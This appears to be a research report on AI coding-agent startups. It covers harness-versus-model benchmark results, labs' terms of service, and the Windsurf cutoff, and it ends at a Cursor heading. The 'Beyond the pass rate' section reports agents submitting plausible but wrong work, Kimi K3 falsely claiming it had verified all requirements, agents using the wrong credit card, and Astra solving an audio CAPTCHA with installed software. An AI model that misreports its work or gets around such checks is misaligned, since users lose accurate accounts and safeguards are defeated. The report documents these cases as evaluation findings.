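Public leaderboard results suggest a larger role for a startup's software. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) collected Terminal-Bench 2.0 results in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent in Copilot CLI and 74 percent in another harness, Terminus-KIRA. GPT-5.3-Codex ranged from 69.1 to 75.7 percent across three independent harnesses. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that such gaps were much larger than the standard errors of most of the relevant entries, but it also concluded that an agent still needs a strong model.

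Much of this difference may come from speed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran GPT 5.4 in Codex and in Terminus-2, a general harness built for the benchmark. Codex scored about 20 points higher, but most of the gap disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times the usual time. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 could do most of the same work but ran out of time under the usual limit. They also had to repair 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, which moved individual scores by up to 12 points, nearly as much as the gap between Copilot CLI and Terminus-KIRA.

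Studies that vary both the model and the harness more systematically mostly find that the model matters more. Buchanan and colleagues report that the original Terminal-Bench 2.0 paper found this on average. In *Agents' Last Exam*, scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed. Liu and Han, who quote those numbers, point out that most came from single runs. *TerminalWorld* (2026) tested eight frontier models and six agents on tasks drawn from recordings of real terminal sessions, and concluded that the harness mainly affected value for money.

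The largest of these projects is less useful for separating the model's effect from the harness's. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for about $40,000. Most benchmarks had only one or two harnesses, often written for that benchmark. The project has since grown to 29,923 runs with 54 models and 13 harnesses, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations are still missing, so the effects can be only partly separated. Kapoor and colleagues also found that a harness can earn a false score through leaked test data, and they excluded a customer-service harness that contained some.

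They also found that a much more expensive model did only slightly better on a test of scientific data analysis, where GPT-5 scored 30 percent and o4-mini scored 27 percent at about a fifth of the cost. The claim that the model matters more than the software is therefore much less certain when comparing two good models on sale in the same month than when comparing a weak model with a strong one, or an old model with a new one.

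### The ARC-AGI-3 gap

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing, without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with the organisation's Standard harness, and 99.9 percent with a Provider Adapter harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. The two scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap is at least as large when the setting is the same.

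| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (cost to the nearest $1,000) | Provider Adapter harness (cost to the nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The harnesses differ in what information they keep available to the model. The Standard harness carries forward notes that Astra selects during a game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary.

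OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown why this matters. The official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so Sol had to interpret the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about one-sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than its score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra suggest the same thing.

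This is the best evidence that a harness can greatly change an agent's ability. But most of the gain came from keeping the model's reasoning instead of discarding it, so the result doesn't show that a startup could add another 37 points to an agent that already keeps its reasoning.

The model upgrade also added more than the harness did, at least when the upgrade is counted first. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent, a gain of 55 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises press reports, including TNW's own, that compared Sol's 7.8 percent directly with Astra's 99.9 percent and so credited the model with both changes. OpenAI's 38.3 percent for Sol can't complete a two-by-two table of models and harnesses, because it comes from the public games, while ARC Prize's scores for Astra come from a semi-private set.

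Any developer who pays for OpenAI's API can build a harness of this kind. Retaining the reasoning takes little more than passing the previous response's ID, and compaction is another setting. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and Codex and recommends that customers do the same. A startup that follows the documentation should therefore get most of the benefit.

The startup can't build its own version of the hidden reasoning, and because OpenAI encrypts that reasoning, the startup can't move it to another supplier either. This makes it harder to offer a choice of models. The easiest way to support several labs is to send them all the same simple kind of request, which is roughly what ARC Prize's Standard harness does. But to get the best from each model, the startup has to build and maintain a separate connection to each lab's features, and each connection ties it more closely to that lab.

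ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code. For each game, Astra wrote its own tools, such as board readers, search programs and planners, and for longer games it wrote small software libraries. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes and later added others for combat and patrols. Startups have usually written such tools themselves. These are small, closed games with fixed rules, far simpler than a company's accounts, but they show that a model can write part of its own harness as needed.

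### Training a model inside a harness

A lab could gain an advantage that no outside engineer can copy by training the model inside its own agent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks inside a harness, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. The model can become adapted to that harness's tools, error messages and stopping rules. If the harness resembles Claude Code or Codex, the lab's agent later runs the model under conditions similar to its training, while a startup's agent does not. A startup that only rents the model can't train it to work with the startup's own harness.

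The advantage could also build on itself, because a lab controls both the model and the harness. *Co-Harness* (2026) describes a loop in which a better harness produces cleaner records of successful work, those records train a better model, and the better model can use a richer harness.

Experiments with open-weight models show that a model can come to depend on the harness it was trained with. According to Thangarajah's *DCAS* (2026), developers had trained many of these models almost entirely on records from OpenHands, and they did much worse in other harnesses, while the same models without that training did not. The loss reached 29 points, according to Liu and Han's summary. In *CoTrace* (2026), a model trained on examples of successful work solved 24.7 percent of a set of software problems in mini-SWE-agent and 35.0 percent in the harness developed alongside it. It ended without producing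 a fix 155 times in mini-SWE-agent and 64 times in its own harness.

Li and colleagues cite a related result from Polar, a system that trains models through unmodified harnesses. The same Qwen model gained 0.6 points from training in Qwen Code, its developer's harness, and 22.6 points from training in Codex. The gain in Qwen Code may have been small because the model had already learned most of what it could from that harness.

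The evidence for frontier models is much weaker. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether agents could complete longer tasks with the labs' harnesses than with the general harnesses it normally uses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct has the model act, look at the result and act again, while Triframe has the model propose several actions, rates them and executes the best. In *Harness or Model?* (2026), Arjmandi compared the labs' harnesses with deepagents, which works with any lab's model. He used 80 tasks from private company code and recent programming contests, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

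| Study | Model | Lab's harness | Outside harness | Lab's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | ReAct | Not significant |
| METR | GPT-5 | Codex | Triframe | Not significant |
| Arjmandi | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's agent kit, 48.8% | deepagents, 50.0% | −1.25 points (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5) |
| Arjmandi | GPT-5.5 | Codex, 55.6% | deepagents, 54.4% | +1.25 points (−4.4 to +6.9) |
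| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code, 95.1% | mini-SWE-agent, 93.1%; OpenCode, 93.4% | About +2 points, not significant |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4 | Claude Code, 49.2% | Four harnesses, 30.2% to 57.1% | −7.9 points against the best |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4 | Codex, 55.6% | Four harnesses, 49.2% to 60.3% | −4.8 points against the best |

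METR resampled its results many times to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, so neither was clearly better, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent. METR cautions that GPT-5-Codex, a variant it did not test, might do much better in Codex than GPT-5 did.

Arjmandi's average for Claude may combine two opposite effects. Anthropic's harness trailed by 9 points on company code but led by 24 on contest problems. He noticed this difference only after seeing the data, and there were only 19 contest problems, so this difference needs a new test.

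The comparison with the best of four outside harnesses is unfair to the labs, because the highest of four noisy scores is probably partly due to luck. Claude Code scored 5 to 8 points above the average of the four on each of the three benchmarks, while Codex stayed within 2 points of that average. Anthropic may therefore have a modest advantage over a typical competitor, but a startup that tests its harness carefully can probably match Anthropic's. These results don't rule out a larger effect from training that the labs haven't done yet, or have done only for unreleased products.

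### Beyond the pass rate

Harnesses differ more in cost than in how many tasks they solve, so startups may contribute more by lowering cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. On Terminal-Bench 4, Astra solved more tasks in PI, at $4.66 each, than in DeepSeek's harness, at $19.94 each. The saving depends on the model. Liu and Han found that costs differed three- to fourfold between harnesses on one of Zhipu's models, but by less than 10 percent on Claude Opus 5.5.

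The very large ratios may be unreliable because harnesses count tokens differently. Arjmandi withdrew his first cost results because his software had counted cached tokens twice for deepagents. After the correction, deepagents cost roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness and 1.2 times as much as Codex, though missing records make it unclear which harness costs less with Claude. Deepagents was also slower with Claude, taking a median of 596 seconds per completed run, compared with 392 for Anthropic's harness.

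Two agents with the same pass rate can also fail in different ways. In Vats and Golev's tests, Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, while OpenHands more often handed in a plausible but wrong solution. A customer has to check the work of an agent that does this much more carefully. Li and colleagues examined 45 tasks that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had failed in one harness, and in 35 of them the agent's final report claimed that it had verified every requirement. Kapoor and colleagues saw agents use the wrong credit card when booking flights. A startup that prevents such mistakes improves its product, even though its pass rate may barely change.

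Sometimes the score rewards behaviour that a customer wouldn't want. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, Astra encountered a CAPTCHA and stopped to ask the user for help. Two harnesses ended the run there, with a score of zero. A third automatically told it to continue, so Astra installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version and received full marks. Asking the user was arguably the right decision, but no user was present. METR noticed the same mismatch in Codex, which often finished by offering further help when there was no user.

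The tests are also a poor measure of how well an agent fits into somebody's work. Liu and Han cut their agents off from the internet because, with web access, most of the runs by DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix. That makes the programming test fair, but an office agent may be useful mainly because it can reach a customer's email, files and accounts. Rankings can change even between different kinds of terminal task. *TerminalWorld* found only a weak correlation, 0.20, between its scores and those on Terminal-Bench.

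An independent harness can also combine models from competing labs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harness called OB-1 scored 82.5 percent with two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, above the 74 percent that Claude Opus 4.6 reached in Terminus-KIRA. It is unclear from the scores whether OB-1 did better because it mixed models or because of the rest of its software. Anthropic and OpenAI have little reason to put each other's models in their own agents, so startups are better placed to build agents that combine them, as long as both labs keep supplying the models.

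## What do contracts and terms of service allow a lab to do to an agent startup?

As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the company stop supplying Claude to a customer on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. A startup accepts these standard terms when it starts using the API. Large customers can negotiate their own contracts, which are rarely public.

OpenAI's standard agreement gives a startup more protection, at least on paper. Under the May 2025 version, OpenAI could generally end the contract early only if the customer became insolvent or broke the agreement and didn't fix the problem. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. The new version keeps some of the clauses below, such as the limit on damages, but others may have changed.

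| | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract without a breach | 30 days' notice | Generally not during the agreed term; 30 days' notice before a renewal |
| Ending it for a breach | 30 days, unless the customer fixes the problem | 30 days, unless the customer fixes the problem |
| Suspending access | No fixed notice | No fixed notice |
| Raising list prices | 30 days after posting, or possibly sooner | 14 days after posting |
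| Transferring the contract to a startup's buyer | Only with Anthropic's consent | Allowed on 30 days' notice if the buyer takes over substantially the whole business |
| Limit on damages | The customer's fees for the past 12 months | The customer's fees for the past 12 months, with exceptions |

OpenAI's agreement protects a startup only during the term, and each customer's order form sets how long that is. A startup is fairly safe with two years left on its term, but not with two months left.

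### Suspension and termination

A lab can suspend a startup's access much faster than it can end the contract. Anthropic may suspend some or all of a customer's access if it "reasonably believes" that the customer has broken its rules, that the law forbids the service or that the service is at risk. It may also suspend access if serving the customer "would result in a material increase in the cost of providing the Services", but the terms don't define a material increase. Anthropic promises only reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the cause is resolved, so a startup could lose access to Claude within minutes without knowing for how long.

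Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI could suspend a customer if the law required it, if the customer broke the agreement, or to deal with a "Security Emergency", which included any use that could expose OpenAI to liability. Cost was not a ground. A machine-written summary by ConductAtlas lists three similar grounds in the current agreement.

A suspension on legal grounds can affect every customer at once. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic responded by suspending both for all users, as reported in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). American startups therefore lost access too, and no notice period protected them. Buying through a cloud company presumably wouldn't have helped either, because the controls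 applied to the models regardless of who sold them.

A startup that thinks a lab has wrongly cut it off has few good remedies. Anthropic's terms require up to 45 days of informal talks before arbitration, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement required up to 60, so a 30-day notice can run out before arbitration begins. Anthropic's terms let a startup ask a court to order continued supply in the meantime, but the startup would have to argue that the contract didn't allow the cutoff. Damages are also limited, because both companies generally exclude lost profits. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute and accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. A startup that pays Anthropic $10 million a year and loses $30 million in subscriptions after a wrongful termination could recover at most $10 million, and perhaps nothing, because the terms exclude that kind of loss.

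If a lab ends only its direct contract with a startup, the startup may still be able to use the same model through a cloud company. This has become easier for OpenAI's models. Until April 2026, Microsoft was the only cloud company that could offer OpenAI's API, but a revised agreement between the two lets OpenAI sell through any cloud, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which reported that Amazon was expected to start offering OpenAI's models within weeks.

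A user's own API key only partly replaces a startup's access to a lab's models. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a personal OpenAI key doesn't work with Cursor's automatic model selection, cloud agents, scheduled automations or command-line version. Cloud agents and automations do the most work without supervision, so the user keeps the model but loses much of Cursor's agent. Developers can also run Codex as an extension inside Cursor, but then they are using OpenAI's agent.

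OpenAI's 2025 agreement also barred customers from transferring API keys to a third party. Read strictly, this ban could apply to a user who enters their key into a startup's product, although Cursor openly lets users do so.

### Capacity and prices

A lab can hurt a startup without suspending or terminating its access, through rate limits that cap how many requests or tokens a customer can send in a minute. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's standard terms set a minimum amount of capacity. OpenAI's agreement forbids customers from bypassing its limits, and an older version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, from May 2024, said that "Google may enforce rate limits".

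Suppose an agent sends a request every 30 seconds for each task. A limit of 4,000 requests a minute supports 2,000 tasks at a time. If the lab lowers the limit to 400, the startup can run only 200 tasks, and its other users have to wait or use another model. The contract is still in force, so the 30 days' notice for termination doesn't obviously apply. A startup might argue that such a deep cut is a partial suspension and needs one of the listed grounds, but Anthropic's terms don't settle the question. They also don't require Anthropic to share a shortage of computing power evenly between its customers and its own agent.

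A cloud account can replace some of the lost capacity if the cloud company has any to spare. A startup can also negotiate reserved capacity in advance, but the supplier will usually want a spending commitment in return. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, any unpaid part of such a commitment became due as soon as the contract ended, unless the customer had ended it because of OpenAI's breach. A startup that lost its contract for breaking the rules could therefore owe money for models it could no longer use.

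Under Anthropic's terms, a price increase takes effect at "the earlier of 30 days after the updates are posted" or when the customer "otherwise receives Notice". On one reading, the new price could apply as soon as Anthropic emails the customer. A startup that sells annual subscriptions can't pass the increase on until its customers renew. Buying Claude through a cloud company may not avoid the increase, since Anthropic also controls the price there.

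A startup has even less protection when its users run its agent on a lab's flat-rate subscription, as OpenClaw's users did until April 2026. Anthropic's subscriptions fall under separate consumer terms, and the startup isn't a party to them.

### The ban on building competitors

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all restrict the use of their models to build rival models, but Anthropic's ban is the broadest. The April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* barred customers from using the service to "develop models that compete with the Services". OpenAI's May 2025 agreement barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models".

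Read literally, "competing product" could include a coding agent, since Anthropic sells Claude Code. The same terms allow customers to use Claude to power products for their own users, but that permission is "subject to these Terms" and therefore to the ban. Anthropic plainly doesn't enforce that reading, because it has supplied Cursor and many other companies that compete with Claude Code. But a small startup on standard terms depends on Anthropic continuing not to enforce it. If Anthropic reasonably believed the startup had broken the ban, it could suspend access without waiting 30 days.

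The ban on training matters most to a startup that wants to depend less on a lab. Its best training data may be the records of its agent's successful work. Researchers have used such records to adapt models to particular harnesses. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that customers own the model's outputs, but a startup still can't use them to train a general coding model that would compete with the lab's. OpenAI's 2025 agreement made two exceptions. A customer could train models that sort or classify data, provided it kept them to itself, so a startup could train a small model to identify difficult requests but not one to answer them. A customer could also fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service.

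A startup can obey the ban and keep its access, but it then needs other training data, such as code its users wrote themselves or outputs from an open-weight model whose licence permits training. Accessing the same lab's model another way is unlikely to avoid the ban, because the lab has the same reason to insist on it there.

Labs can't easily see what customers do with outputs, so enforcement is patchy. Anthropic has accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*. Users also found hidden code in Claude Code that could flag people in China or connected to a Chinese lab. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said it was an experiment from March 2026 to prevent distillation and account abuse, and that stronger safeguards had replaced it.

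One researcher's unconfirmed complaint from November 2026 suggests that automated enforcement may restrict more than copying outputs. Shao, a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, said he was using an open model to generate training examples and Claude only to submit jobs and analyse the results. He said Anthropic's systems switched him from Claude Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5, ended active sessions and blocked attempts to run two common fine-tuning methods. The Russian technology site iXBT, which reported the complaint, noted that Anthropic had not commented and that outsiders couldn't tell what had triggered the restrictions.

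If Shao's account is right, Anthropic's terms could still prohibit what he was doing, because they ban using Claude to train a competing model even if none of Claude's text goes into the training data. Agent startups that have Claude Code or a similar agent manage their training runs could therefore lose a tool for developing a replacement model, while their products kept access to Claude. The terms don't define "competing", so it's unclear whether a student's fine-tuned model competes with Claude at all.

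### A new owner

Neither company's standard terms contain a change-of-control clause, which would let the supplier end the contract when the customer gets a new owner. Anthropic's terms do forbid customers to transfer the contract without its consent, so a buyer that takes over only the startup's business and contracts needs Anthropic's permission. A buyer can often avoid that restriction by acquiring the startup's shares, because the startup remains the same legal customer. The form of the deal makes little practical difference, however, because Anthropic can end the contract with 30 days' notice in either case.

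OpenAI's negotiated contract with Cursor allowed cancellation within a limited period after a change of control. After SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, OpenAI invoked this right, though it later reversed its decision. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August, proposed to end access on 12 November and described this as the maximum notice the contract allowed. That was eleven weeks' notice, compared with 30 days in Anthropic's standard terms. But OpenAI also said it would give Cursor no future models, so part of the loss would begin at once.

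Negotiating a contract doesn't protect a startup in every respect. Cursor's contract gave OpenAI a way out that OpenAI's 2025 standard agreement lacked. Cursor presumably got something in exchange, perhaps capacity or lower prices, but the contract isn't public. OpenAI said it typically uses custom contracts with large partners to make sure they comply with its terms and run its models safely at scale.

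Customers who sign a negotiated order form get more protection from later changes. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, an update to the standard text didn't affect order forms that both parties had already signed, but a startup that had clicked through an order page could be subject to new terms after 30 days. Even with a signed form, new terms for a later service applied as soon as the customer used that service. OpenAI's *Service Terms*, updated in November 2026, also override a customer's agreement if the two conflict. In the 2025 ranking, only the order form took precedence over those service terms, so the order form was the safest place for a promise about price or supply.

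### Limits by country and ownership

The labs decide in which countries a startup may offer an agent that runs on their models. Google let developers make products available to users only "within an available region". OpenAI's 2025 agreement set a similar limit and let OpenAI suspend access for breaking it and update the list of supported countries. If a lab removes a country from its list, a startup must stop serving customers there or switch them to another model.

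Anthropic's terms excluded companies in China and certain other places, but some of them still used Claude through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any company whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes companies "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered in such a region. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force these companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that they might distill Claude to compete with American firms.

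The 50 percent figure is one example of control, so a smaller stake doesn't guarantee that a startup can keep using Claude. If a Chinese company owned 40 percent of a Singapore startup and could appoint most of its board, the broader wording would probably cover the startup. Founders could lose their model supplier by accepting an investment. Whether the rule covers Manus depends on its Chinese investors' combined shares and voting rights.

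Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on the AI industry, told AFP that no major US AI company had previously imposed a formal, public prohibition of this kind. He expected it to have a modest commercial effect because many Chinese groups already faced barriers or preferred local models. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* quotes an Anthropic executive who put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

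The best-documented cases involve large Chinese groups rather than independent startups. Trae, a coding product that ByteDance runs from Singapore, dropped Claude after Anthropic enforced the rule, according to Chang and Hsiao's *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models*. Trae emailed its users on 4 November 2025, two months after Anthropic's announcement. GMT8 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025) reports that Trae promised users the same level of performance from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, and that Tencent's coding tool had also removed Claude. Trae had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but its list included two American models, so Anthropic's rule didn't cut it off from other American labs.

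The rule also did not completely close the other routes to Claude. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, were still accessing it through overseas subsidiaries and cloud services. Microsoft's Azure was one of those services, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Anthropic said it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rule. It can also check users' identities under an updated policy effective on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*, some people said that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified their identity with Chinese passports, while others said they could still use Claude. A startup that relied on these routes could lose access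 at the next check, which would make it hard to build a business on them.

### Five days or eleven weeks

Notice protects a startup only if it gives it enough time to move its agent to another model. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice before Anthropic cut most of its direct capacity in 2025, while Cursor was to have eleven weeks.

Suppose a startup's agent runs on one lab's model and serves tens of thousands of people a day, and the startup has no contract with another supplier. Its engineers can begin adapting prompts and tools on the first day, using an ordinary developer account at a second lab, while its managers negotiate for enough capacity to serve everyone. The engineers start testing when the new prompts are ready, and they move users in stages once the tests are complete and the capacity is available. The times below are assumptions.

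| Step | Assumed length | Starts | Ends | Progress on day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 21 days | Day 0 | Day 21 | Negotiations under way |
| Prompts and tools | 14 days | Day 0 | Day 14 | About a third complete |
| Testing | 14 days | Day 14 | Day 28 | Not started |
| Moving users | 21 days | Day 28 | Day 49 | Not started |

Since the startup can arrange capacity while it adapts and tests the agent, only the slower of those two tracks counts:

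total time = the longer of (capacity) and (prompts + testing) + moving users = 28 + 21 = 49 days

With eleven weeks' notice, the startup finishes moving to the new model four weeks before it loses the old one. With Anthropic's standard 30 days, it would lose the old model 19 days before the move is complete, and with five days' notice, 44 days before. The startup would probably send everyone to the new model before it was ready, if it could get the capacity, and fix the faults as users complained. If 1 percent of the remaining affected users left on each day of the gap, it would lose about 17 percent of them with 30 days' notice and 36 percent with five.

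Some of the work is easier to move than the table assumes. Popular AI points out that prompts, tests and written project instructions are easier to transfer between suppliers than memory or automations stored on a particular platform. Testing may take longer, because small differences in pass rate are hard to detect even with hundreds of tasks. Capacity could be the worst problem. If the second lab is short of computing power and needs eight weeks to provide enough, the move takes exactly eleven weeks, which leaves no time to spare.

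Getting the same model through a cloud company would save the startup more time than a slightly longer notice period would, because it could keep its prompts and skip most of the testing. If the cloud company needed 21 days to provide capacity and the switch took three more, the startup would finish in 24 days, within Anthropic's standard notice but not within five days. To be ready in five days, it would need a second model already serving some users and a supplier that could add capacity almost immediately.

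## What happened when labs moved to cut off Windsurf and Cursor?

Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude in June 2025 and restored it about six weeks later, after Windsurf's planned sale to OpenAI had collapsed. In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, but it did not cut off access at the deadline and signed a new agreement in December. Cursor had to wait for OpenAI's newest model but kept every OpenAI model it already offered. Both disputes began when a rival of the lab moved to buy the startup.

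### Windsurf, May to July 2025

Anthropic published a case study crediting Claude with the early success of Windsurf's code editor, which gained 10,000 users in two days and hundreds of thousands by the end of its second week. Van Klinken (2025) reports in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* that Windsurf's annual revenue had reached $100 million by April 2025. That month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Some outlets soon wrote as if the sale had gone through, but OpenAI never completed it.

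When Anthropic released Claude 4 on 22 May, it gave direct access to Cursor, Devin and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, but not to Windsurf. Windsurf's users could use Claude Sonnet 4 only with a personal Anthropic key, which developers found more expensive and more awkward than using a model included in their subscription.

On 3 June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic was also withdrawing nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the older Claude 3.x models. He had received less than five days' notice (Blumberg, 2025, *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf’s Access to Claude Models*). Windsurf had offered to pay for the full capacity. According to Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which its later owner, Cognition, now hosts, other providers could supply some Claude 3.x capacity, but not enough at such short notice for everyone who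 wanted it. Windsurf therefore reserved that capacity for paying customers and removed the models from free accounts and from trials of its paid plan.

| Users | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, from early June | Claude Sonnet 4, late May to mid-July | Claude Sonnet 4, from 16 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | Included, with possible shortages | Own key only | Included |
| Free | Own key only | Own key only | Own key only |

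Windsurf also tried to move people to other models. It cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from one credit per request to three-quarters of a credit. Users could also choose Windsurf's own free SWE-1 models or a discounted GPT-4.1, according to Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*. Neowin expected the need for a personal key to put off many free users.

Gemini was a reasonable replacement for the older Claude models that Anthropic withdrew from Windsurf, but not for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic withheld. In the figures Anthropic published with Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 63.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 62.3 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72.7 percent. Labs choose their own harnesses for such tests, so a Windsurf user wouldn't have seen exactly that gap. Still, Anthropic probably did more harm by refusing Windsurf the new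 model in May than by withdrawing the old ones in June, although the withdrawal got most of the attention.

### Anthropic's two reasons

At a conference that week, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, gave the reports of OpenAI's purchase as the main reason for the decision, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and was waiting for new infrastructure from Amazon. A company spokesman, Steve Mnich, combined the two reasons, saying Anthropic was prioritizing "sustainable partnerships", according to The American Bazaar (2025).

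The shortage explains why Anthropic might refuse a customer, but not why it chose Windsurf. Anthropic found capacity for Cursor, Devin and Copilot on the day it launched Claude 4. It also wasn't refusing every company with ties to OpenAI, since Copilot's owner, Microsoft, was then OpenAI's largest investor. Most likely, the shortage meant Anthropic would lose little revenue by refusing a customer, since others would buy the same capacity, and it chose Windsurf because OpenAI was expected to buy it. Windsurf would presumably have stopped paying for Claude before long anyway.

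The Decoder suggested that Anthropic also wanted to keep data generated by Claude away from OpenAI. Kaplan didn't mention this in the remarks the press reported, but it would be a sensible worry, since Anthropic's terms forbid customers from training competing models on its outputs.

Windsurf was still independent when this happened, as van Klinken noted. OpenAI's offer lapsed on 11 July. Press reports largely blamed Microsoft, whose agreement with OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's technology and might have given it rights to Windsurf's too. Nobody involved has publicly blamed the loss of access to Claude, though it can't have made Windsurf more attractive.

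On the day the offer lapsed, Google announced that it was hiring Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff. It reportedly paid $2.4 billion for the hires and a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology. Jeff Wang, the head of business, became interim chief executive of the remaining company, which had about 250 employees. On 14 July Cognition, the maker of Devin, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including the product and the brand. By 16 July, paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

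This sequence comes close to testing Anthropic's motives. Windsurf's product stayed much the same and competed with Claude Code throughout. Anthropic refused to supply Windsurf when OpenAI was the expected owner, and was supplying it again within five days of that sale collapsing. Anthropic's capacity can't have changed much in that time. But two other changes could also explain the renewed supply. Cognition was already an Anthropic customer and may have been able to share its allocation with Windsurf, and Windsurf may have looked like less of a competitor without its founders.

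### Did Windsurf lose users or revenue?

Neither Windsurf nor Anthropic published Windsurf's user numbers before and after the cutoff, or the share of its traffic that went to Claude. The best-known evidence of a loss comes from one customer, Ronald Mannak, a startup founder who programs in Apple's Swift language and had used Windsurf since late 2024. He told TechCrunch that he had moved to Cursor because Claude 4 was a large improvement for his work and was easier to use there. He switched in the weeks before the June cutoff became public, so Windsurf lost him because Anthropic had refused to supply Claude 4, not because it later cut off the older models.

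Two revenue figures offer only weak evidence of how the cutoff affected Windsurf. Press reports put its revenue at $100 million a year in April, and Cognition put it at $82 million when it announced the purchase in July. If both figures measured the same thing, revenue fell by 18 percent in three months while demand for coding agents was growing quickly. But the April figure may have been rounded up or calculated differently. Cognition also said that revenue from business customers was doubling every quarter, so any fall must have come from individuals.

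Individual subscribers had the most reason to leave, because they follow model releases closely and can cancel in a minute. But they also had other reasons that summer, including weeks of doubt about who would own Windsurf. The loss of Claude could have caused anywhere from none to nearly all of the decline.

### Cursor, April to December 2026

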